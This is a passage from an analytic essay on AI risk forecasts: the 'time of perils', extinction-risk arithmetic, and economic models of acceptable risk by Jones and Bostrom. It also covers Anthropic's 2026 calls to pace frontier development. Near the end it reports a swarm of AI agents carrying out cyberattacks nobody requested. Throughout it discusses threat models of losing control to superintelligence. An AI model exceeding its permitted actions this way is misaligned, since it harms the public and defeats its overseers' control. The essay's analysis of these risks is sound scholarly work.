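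The speaker can remove the contradiction by saying that AI will end scarcity unless it kills everyone first. If extinction has a 12% chance, abundance then has an 88% chance. But this leaves no probability for any other outcome, which makes the forecast two-peaked in the most extreme way.

The law of total probability provides another check when a speaker gives several probabilities for the same event. Someone who puts the risk at 10% overall, 20% if companies race and 15% if they don't has made a mistake, because the overall risk must lie between 15% and 20%. Neither check can detect a conflict between doom and abundance when a speaker gives a probability for only one of them. Hubinger gave no probability for abundance alongside his 10%, so his warning would be compatible with almost any hope he might express, short of certainty.

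## A dangerous period followed by plenty

A forecaster who expects either ruin or plenty may also expect a short period of great danger, which philosophers call the time of perils, followed by lasting safety and abundance if humanity survives. On this view, an executive can sincerely warn of disaster in the next few years or decades and promise abundance after that.

### Sagan's adolescence and Ord's precipice

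The astronomer Carl Sagan named this period the "time of perils", in a passage that the philosopher David Thorstad quotes in *High risk, low reward*. Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures evolve, discover the laws of nature and soon gain the power to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom. A character in the film of his novel *Contact* calls the period "technological adolescence", which is a more comforting phrase because most adolescents grow up regardless of what anyone does.

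In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford moral philosopher Toby Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He counts extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, so his term closely matches "catastrophe" as used here.

| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
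|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA finds even that range surprisingly narrow for such a subject, and notes that Ord doesn't make clear whether the AI figure includes deliberate misuse. Ord explained how he reached that figure in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century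 and, if they did, a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that such a dangerous period could last only a few centuries, because humanity would either reduce the risk or succumb to it. He calls the safety that success would bring "existential security". In his version, survivors would still have to make good choices about how to use their safety and plenty. He doesn't expect them to know at once what to do, so he proposes a "long reflection" in which they would work it out.

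*Critical review of The Precipice* rejects the idea that the present is unusually dangerous. It argues that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are much less likely to cause a catastrophe than Ord believes. If this is right, the peak at the catastrophic end of the forecast is small.

Another doubt, raised by MacAskill, is that if humanity might last a million centuries, it would be surprising for ours to be the most important. Ord replied in the interview that some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once, which makes early centuries more likely candidates. Because about 5% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, he thought a starting estimate near one in 20 was more reasonable than one in a million. Even someone who gave his reasoning only 10% of the weight would get about one in 200.

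### Amodei's two essays

Amodei described the period of plenty before he described the dangerous one leading to it. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he assumed that "powerful AI" would arrive fairly soon, and considered the five to ten years afterwards. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought it could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold and defeat most diseases. His "dream scenario" for poor countries was economic growth of 20% a year, which would multiply their income about sixfold in a decade.

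In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called a sequel to the first. It opens with the scene from *Contact*. Amodei then writes that in the earlier essay he had tried to imagine a society that had already grown up, dealt with the dangers and learned to use powerful AI with skill and compassion. In the new essay he set out to confront "the rite of passage itself".

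The first essay therefore leaves out how the civilisation survived the dangerous period. It mentions alignment mainly in passing, in a list of limits on what AI could achieve. Amodei writes that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, noticed the same gap at the time. In *AI #86* he called the essay mostly good and described it as an outline of what people could do with powerful AI if they had years of relative normality to use it.

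The first essay does propose a political route to a good outcome. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI by controlling the supply of chips, and then to win over other countries with its military superiority and an offer to share the benefits. However, this plan assumes that the coalition's AI does what the coalition wants.

In the second essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in one place in about 2027. He sorts the dangers into five groups. The first four largely match his list at Davos that month, from uncontrollable AI to lost jobs, and the fifth is the side effects of rapid change. He thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. He ends with a choice between building the society described in the first essay and succumbing to "slavery and destruction". This is close to a two-peaked forecast in which the dangers come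 before any abundance, but he attaches no probabilities to it and says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey even likelihood.

If Amodei is right about his fifth group of dangers, the dangerous period would continue after the plenty begins. For this group, he assumes that humanity has dealt with the other four and is already enjoying a century of scientific progress in a decade. New problems would then arrive just as quickly. For example, attempts to make people more intelligent might also make them unstable, and people might let AI systems direct every detail of their lives. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent such problems, but says this isn't guaranteed.

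Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, praises many parts of the second essay but thinks it underplays the danger. He dislikes the mild phrase "autonomy risks" for something that could kill everyone, and thinks the essay commits Amodei to racing while asking governments for too little. (By September 2026 Amodei was calling for slower development.)

Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of caricaturing pessimists. Amodei writes that the usual argument for disaster assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky says the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would have as much use for power as one that wanted only paperclips. This answers the point about narrow goals but not Amodei's broader point that training has repeatedly produced behaviour nobody predicted from theory, which is a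 reason to distrust confident forecasts of either safety or disaster.

A more damaging criticism of the idea of a temporary dangerous period is that Amodei treats AI progress as though it would pause once AI reached genius level. Mowshowitz expects such AIs to start improving AI immediately, so that people would pass the point of no return before they had years to adapt. Amodei does expect AI to build its own successors, perhaps within a year or two, but his list of dangers mostly describes AI at one level of ability. Harlan Stewart, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Amodei predicts superhuman AI within a few years while relying on trial and error to make it safe. A shorter dangerous period would leave less time for that trial and error.

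### The arithmetic of a dangerous century

Suppose first that the danger never passes and that humanity faces a one-in-six risk of catastrophe in every century. The chance of surviving ten centuries is (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%. The expected number of further centuries is the chance of completing the first, plus the chance of completing the second, and so on:

5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = 5

Suppose instead that the risk is one in six for one century and 0.1% per century after that. The chance of surviving ten centuries rises to about 83%. A civilisation that survives the first century can expect to survive 999 more on average, so the expected total is 5/6 × (1 + 999), or about 830 centuries. The first century is equally dangerous in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the lower risk in later centuries.

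| Risk per century after the first | Catastrophe in the first century | Catastrophe in centuries 2 to 100 | Survival beyond 100 centuries | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still 1 in 6 | 17% | 83% | Almost 0% | 5 |
| 1% | 17% | 53% | 31% | 83 |
| 0.1% | 17% | 8% | 75% | 833 |
| 0.1% for ten centuries, then 1 in 6 again | 17% | 83% | Almost 0% | 13 |

Only the third row divides most of the probability between an early end and a very long future. In the second row, the risk has fallen by a factor of about 17, yet catastrophe in the intermediate centuries is still the most likely result. In the last row, the risk falls just as sharply as in the third, but ten safe centuries make little difference because the danger returns. The sequence therefore produces two peaks only if risk falls sharply and stays low. (Even in the third row, the second peak is visible only on a scale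 that groups lifespans by factors of ten, since each later century is slightly less likely than the one before it to be the last.)

A very low risk of extinction is possible in principle, because humanity has already lived with one. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had carried a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion. But early humans didn't have engineered viruses or AI, so their survival doesn't show that a technologically powerful civilisation can be equally safe.

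### Thorstad's challenge

Thorstad (2022) first challenged the assumption that risk will fall in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. He was disputing a common argument that reducing the risk of catastrophe is more valuable when that risk is higher.

If the risk is the same in every century and people can affect only their own century's risk, a higher risk does not make removing it more valuable. It gives people more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future they would save. Removing all of this century's risk adds one century to the expected future whether the constant risk is one in six (from five centuries to six) or 1% (from 99 to 100). Ord accepts this result.

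If risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, removing this century's risk raises the expected future from about 833 centuries to 1,000. That is a gain of 167 centuries, compared with one if risk stayed constant. Anyone who says both that catastrophe is likely soon and that preventing it would secure an immense future is therefore assuming a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but later falls sharply.

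The length of the dangerous period matters too. Thorstad compares facing a 20% daily chance of dying for a weekend with facing it for a year. Someone should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but death is almost certain over the year, so it might be better to enjoy the time left. If the risk to humanity is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries, but only 0.4 centuries if it lasts twenty.

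Thorstad's main challenge is that new technology, the usual reason for thinking risk is high now, should make the future even more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no particular sign that people were running out of new risks to discover, which supports Thorstad's argument. A defender of the time of perils needs to explain what will make risk fall instead.

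### What could make the risk fall

Sagan and Ord hope humanity will become wiser. Ord suggests that humanity as a whole might acquire virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals don't change much. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen soon or reduce risk enough. He notes that several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world under one government would multiply the number of people it had reason to protect by no more than twenty. If risk fell in proportion, from one in six to about 0.8%, humanity could expect to survive for about 100 centuries. But there is no reason to expect risk to fall in proportion, because ending the rivalry between countries might remove the main reason for an arms race and so reduce the danger by much more.

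A related argument is that growing wealth could eventually reduce risk. In a 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner assumed that richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a catastrophe. A society that allocated its resources well would therefore move workers and research into safety as it grew richer, and risk would rise at first but eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the model attributes risk to consumption, when most of it comes from technology. Safety research can also create danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. And each country has an incentive to leave the expense of protecting the world to others.

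A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought that Aschenbrenner's result depended mostly on two assumptions: that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and that it does so quickly. Those assumptions are close to the conclusion itself.

Experience since 2020 gives only modest support to hopes for better institutions. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord writes that Covid united people for a few months before they divided along familiar political lines, and that the World Health Organization didn't live up to his high opinion of it. Later spending on pandemic defence was disappointing. Humanity's tools for protecting itself improved much more than its ability to cooperate. Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when the previous record for a vaccine was ten years.

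Settling space would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But Ord puts all natural risk at one in 10,000, so eliminating it would hardly change the total. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, and that would remain even if a second planet halted every other kind of catastrophe. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence able to control Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but people will not build them for millennia. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) responds to Thorstad that humanity probably won't last without some fundamental change, since dealing with one danger at a time isn't enough. That argument gives us a reason to hope for such a change, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

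For AI companies, the most important candidate is aligned AI that protects humanity. Thorstad leaves this possibility out of his paper because it raises too many questions about AI to settle there. Aligned AI's clear advantage over the other proposals is that it could reduce many risks within decades. Such a system might detect engineered viruses early, check that countries were obeying treaties and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival.

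If surviving the arrival of superintelligence removed the risk from AI for good but left Ord's other risks unchanged, humanity would still face a risk of roughly 8% per century and could expect only about ten more centuries. For humanity to last far longer, the protector would also have to eliminate nearly all of the remaining danger.

The protective AI would also have to stay aligned. Suppose people replace it every ten years, and each replacement has a 0.5% chance of being catastrophically misaligned. The risk from replacements alone is then almost 5% per century. To keep that risk at 0.1%, each replacement would need a failure rate of about one in 10,000. Older systems might make newer ones safer, but Amodei warns in his second essay that systems trained in similar ways could fail together.

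Like Bostrom's singleton, a protector strong enough to stop every threat could also keep a tyrant in power forever. Amodei warns that overreacting to AI-enabled terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as a catastrophe, so protection of that kind might only replace one source of existential risk with another. Aligned AI could produce the sharp and lasting fall in risk that the story depends on, but nobody has shown that it would.

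### How a passage differs from a gamble

Terrible things can happen on the way to a good result, so a dangerous period differs from the coin toss that people who expect ruin or plenty sometimes describe. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus could kill millions and mass unemployment could last for a decade, yet the survivors might still build a safe and wealthy world. A forecast of the final outcome would place this future in the peak for good results, whatever it was like to live through.

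The total risk also depends on how long the danger lasts. Spread evenly over a century, Ord's estimate of the risk is about 0.18% per year. At that rate, a 25-year dangerous period would carry a total risk of only 4.5%. But if hurrying made each year five times as dangerous, the total would be 20%, which is higher than the risk over the full century at the original rate. Hurrying therefore lowers the total risk only if it shortens the period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk.

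Part of the danger comes from a single step, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and depends on how well people have prepared rather than building up each year. On Ord's figures, that step has a 20% chance of ending badly. Waiting ten more years would expose humanity to a little under one percentage point of risk from everything else. If the extra preparation lowered the 20% to 18%, waiting would make survival more likely, even if an aligned AI would have removed all the other risks immediately. This calculation leaves out people who would die of diseases that AI could have cured sooner, and it assumes that nobody else takes the step in the meantime.

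The dangerous period may also be much shorter than Ord imagined. In September 2026, Christiano estimated a 15% risk of losing control within three years, which is nearly as high as Ord's risk for a whole century. With so little time to correct mistakes, people might have to rely on preparations they had already made, and getting through the period would be much like a gamble.

### Plenty first, then the end

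Sam Altman described the sequence in reverse in 2015, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator. Mike Curtis of Airbnb was interviewing him on stage at a company conference. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes Business Insider's report of the event, in which Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a longer version of the quote, in which founders create those companies "with serious machine learning".

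Taken literally, this forecast has a prosperous period followed by a final outcome with one large peak, at catastrophe, rather than two. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows the same order.

Whether danger or plenty comes first changes what people should conclude from early success. New medicines and rapid growth could be signs that humanity is nearly safe if danger comes first, but they offer no reassurance if plenty does, as in that story.

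Tom's Guide argues that Altman was acknowledging a tension rather than making a forecast, and his flippant tone supports that reading. He also talked as though people could still change the outcome, saying in the same interview that if he were President Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research.

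## Whether building AI contradicts the warnings

Many critics think that anyone who believed AI had a 10–25% chance of causing a catastrophe would stop building it. Since the leading companies have not stopped, these critics conclude that the warnings are marketing. A two-peaked forecast doesn't resolve this objection, because someone can expect either ruin or plenty without contradiction and still have no good reason to risk building AI.

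### The marketing objection

Critics often compare AI to an aircraft. If the engineers who built a plane said it had a 10% chance of crashing, hardly anyone would board it. If the engineers then boarded with their families, the other passengers would assume they had never believed the figure.

The charge of marketing doesn't require anyone to lie because, as Serazio argues, sincere fear can also help sell the product. He recalls that Musk and others signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for an immediate moratorium, and that investors still put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI afterwards. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, more bluntly calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says that talk of slowing the "frontier" "functions like a moat", protecting the company from competitors.

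However, Serazio also calls AI deeply unpopular. Warnings are at least a risky sales technique, because a warning that impresses investors may also repel customers and invite regulation.

The objection also assumes that a person who believed the risk was large would stop building AI. That follows only if the benefits are too small to justify the risk and stopping would reduce it. People who build AI say that the benefits are worth the risk, or that others would build the technology anyway.

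### How much risk the benefits could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. His answer depends on the value of a year of life and on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off.

To value life, he starts from the $10 million that economists typically assign to a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times average annual consumption of about $40,000.

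Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1, a case called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3, a quarter as much.

A simplified case shows why this number matters so much. Set the utility of being dead at 0, today's consumption at 1 and the utility of living at today's consumption at 6. If consumption rises to c, the utility of being alive becomes

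6 + ln c with log utility, or 7 − 1/c with risk aversion of 2

A gamble with a probability p of killing everyone is worth taking if (1 − p) times the new utility exceeds the current utility of 6. With log utility, a tenfold rise in consumption raises utility to 8.3, which justifies a risk of up to 28%. With risk aversion of 2, utility can never reach 7, so no amount of consumption justifies a risk above 1/7, or about 14%.

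| Rise in consumption | Highest acceptable risk, log utility | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

The 6 in these formulas is the same as Jones's. At today's level, extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1, so a year of life with a utility of 6 is worth six years of consumption. The limit for risk aversion of 2 is 1/(1 + this value). To accept a 25% risk of extinction for the sake of wealth alone, someone with that much risk aversion would have to value a year of life at only three years of consumption, half of Jones's figure.

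Jones's own limits are lower still, because people would get richer without AI too. He assumes ordinary growth of 2% a year and discounts the future at 2%, half for impatience and half for mortality. With risk aversion of 2, accounting for ordinary growth halves the limit from 1/7 to 1/14 (7.1%), even if AI makes consumption infinite overnight.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
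|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Longer lives make the biggest difference for cautious people. In the last two columns, AI halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Because the loss from a catastrophe and the gain from better medicine are both measured in years of life, the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 25%, the figure Amodei has given for things going very badly, could therefore just about justify building AI, but only if they expected it to double lifespans. The cures that AI executives promise support their decision to build it far more than the promised wealth does.

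Small differences in the risk can reverse the conclusion. In another version of the model, AI brings 10% growth for as long as people run it, and each year of running it carries a fixed risk of extinction. With log utility and a yearly risk of 1%, society should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. At 2% a year, society should shut it down at once. Society should continue only while a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth less than the growth rate divided by the risk. That ratio is 10 at a 1% risk and 5 at a 2% risk, and a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can estimate the real risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%.

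Caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, because more would be lost in a catastrophe. It raises the acceptable risk if AI also lengthens lives. In one of Jones's examples, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI but 0.05% with it, since fewer people die each year. A successful future with AI then counts for about eleven times as much as one without it, so risks of up to 91% become acceptable. Few people would want to act on that result, which shows how much a small change in the assumptions can alter the answer.

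Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse would set a lower limit on acceptable risk.

He mostly compares using AI with never using it. He notes that investing in safety might lower the risk, which could make it better to wait. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some length of pause was best in certain cases. So even if the benefits of AI justify the risk compared with never building it, they may not justify building it now.

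### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He argues that for them, developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, because they will all otherwise die within decades.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy whenever

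(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

Waiting might make the launch safer, but some people would die in the meantime. Bostrom's basic timing model gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years. If the risk at launch is 20%, one more year of safety work is worth the wait only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. He finds that the best delay usually ranges from nothing to a few years. When safety progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching early is better. Very fast progress also makes a long wait unnecessary. But if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch.

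The constant death rate makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, less than 1% of the world's population. At that rate, cutting the risk by about half a percentage point would justify a year's wait. The best delays would therefore be longer than in his basic model, though probably still much shorter than the permanent bans some people want.

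He also considers a pause after developers have AI that is ready to launch. Researchers could then study the real system, so he expects safety to improve quickly for a few months and more slowly after that. In many of his scenarios, it is best to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If so, companies should be most willing to slow down when competition gives them the strongest reason to launch.

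In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for "accelerationism", a position he finds "abhorrent". The most important objection is that Bostrom leaves out future people. If the aim is to protect humanity's whole future, waiting adds little risk, since Ord's figures imply less than one percentage point of risk per decade from causes other than AI. In Bostrom's basic model, by contrast, 22% of people now alive would die within ten years. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for future generations if they reduce existential risk. In the discussion under the forum version of his paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse overall.

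Medical progress could also change the answer. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. One reader complained that he never examines how likely this is. The likelihood matters a great deal because AI systems already on sale might help bring about such a fall.

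Bostrom says his results do not imply any particular policy. A badly designed pause could move AI development into secret or military projects, or require a system of control that outlasts the danger. Hardware could also keep improving during a pause and make progress explosive afterwards. His paper supports the more limited claim that someone who cared about the people alive today could believe the risk is high and still want to build superintelligence.

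### Taking a risk for other people

A company that launches superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who had refused it, whereas surgical patients and airline passengers choose the risk for themselves. If the company put the risk of extinction at 10%, it would be accepting more than 800 million expected deaths.

The people affected also have different interests. Bostrom accepts that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones's model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. In the simplified case with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American could accept a risk of up to 29% in exchange for unlimited consumption, while someone who consumes ten times the average could accept only 1.4%. Based on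 consumption alone, AI executives should therefore be among the people least willing to take the risk.

AI developers have other reasons to take the gamble. Bostrom notes that people involved in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than humanity should. That makes sense, because a selfish person can lose only their own life, whereas extinction would also deprive humanity of every future generation.

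Refusing to build AI also harms people who haven't agreed to it. If superintelligence would have cured a disease, a ban would deny that cure to people who die of the disease during the ban. No policy could have everyone's consent, so the fairest approach is to decide through laws that people can influence and later change. Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI. A company lacks the authority to make this decision alone, even if it has calculated the risk correctly.

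This objection is to the builders' actions and gives no reason to doubt their sincerity. A surgeon who operates on someone without permission may still believe the operation is worth the risk.

### Whether others would build it anyway

The comparison with a dangerous plane fails because a traveller who refuses to board stays safe, while a company that stops building AI is still exposed to whatever other companies build. The company's decision should therefore depend on how much the total risk would change if it stopped.

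A person's p(doom) can't show whether they should stop building AI, because that depends on how stopping would change the risk. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% while Anthropic is in the race. They have a reason to keep building if they think the risk would rise to 27% without Anthropic, because the remaining companies would take less care. They have a reason to stop if they think it would fall to 22%, because rivals would feel less pressure to hurry.

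Amodei defends Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by arguing that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers and governments behave. He therefore rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He also argues that Anthropic shows careful practices can succeed commercially, which encourages its competitors to copy them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says the companies usually become more interested in these practices afterward.

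He concedes that this influence is strongest when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices in the industry are woefully inadequate.

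Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stopped building AI, so it is very hard to test which effect is larger. Every company can also make the same argument, so all of them may keep building and give one another a reason to hurry.

It is easier to check what AI developers ask governments to do than why they build AI. Someone who builds it only because others would do so anyway should welcome a rule that slows everyone down, if inspectors could verify that competitors obey it. If a company cites its competitors as a reason to continue but opposes any rule that would restrain them, people have good reason to doubt its explanation.

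### Amodei's call for a slower pace

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it essentially impossible to slow or stop AI development, because autocracies would continue if democracies held back. By June his company was suggesting a global mechanism to slow or even pause development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the suggestion included few specifics and would have required the other leading laboratories to take part.

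On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). It opens with the benefits. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and create a world of abundance. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then turns to the risks and says companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable.

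Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in what he calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

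The essay proposes three steps. In the first, each company would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't itself slow development.

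Amodei says he saw little point in a pause in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning fits Bostrom's point that researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones.

Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and Trent reports that Hassabis did so within hours. White writes in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were more mixed. The rivals gave up little by supporting the essay, since it didn't oblige them to do anything until companies and governments had agreed on limits.

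Asking for a slower race is also easier for a company that is leading it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning at the time. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that anyone can rely on the industry to restrain itself.

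In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was worried, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". He also criticises comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can punish a bank, but an evaluator with no such power can only report what it finds. This is Karpf's best point because it applies even if Amodei is sincere.

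Anthropic's decision to sell shares is weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that the company went public on 19 November. A company that wanted only profit would have done this, but so would a company that believed it had to keep up with less careful rivals and needed the money.

### What Anthropic has done since

Amodei announced in the second essay, eleven days after the share sale, that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. More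 than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and related work, joining dozens who had already moved. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require all companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

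Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. He thought this was a slight underestimate.

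| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are medians that assume companies keep waiting throughout rapid self-improvement. He supports the idea but thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

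Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop. After reading the second essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Amodei still rejects stopping, calling it "infeasible and undesirable". Only its infeasibility depends on what competitors would do. He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". If competitors were his only reason to continue, learning that AI could not be made safe wouldn't give him a reason to stop, because they would still be building it.

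Anthropic's lobbying makes its record less clear. In October, someone leaked a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft conceded far too much. He quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because ideas such as those in the September essay were too new.

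On 7 December Amodei admitted that parts of the draft would have blocked state laws too broadly, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He also said that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He promised to support the measures in his second essay, with federal rules mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. The votes and amendments that the company backs over the next few months will be a better test of its intentions than either essay.

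### What conduct can show about sincerity

Coxon and Hubinger both say that AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. If people with such similar fears can make opposite choices, a decision to keep building is weak evidence of what someone believes.

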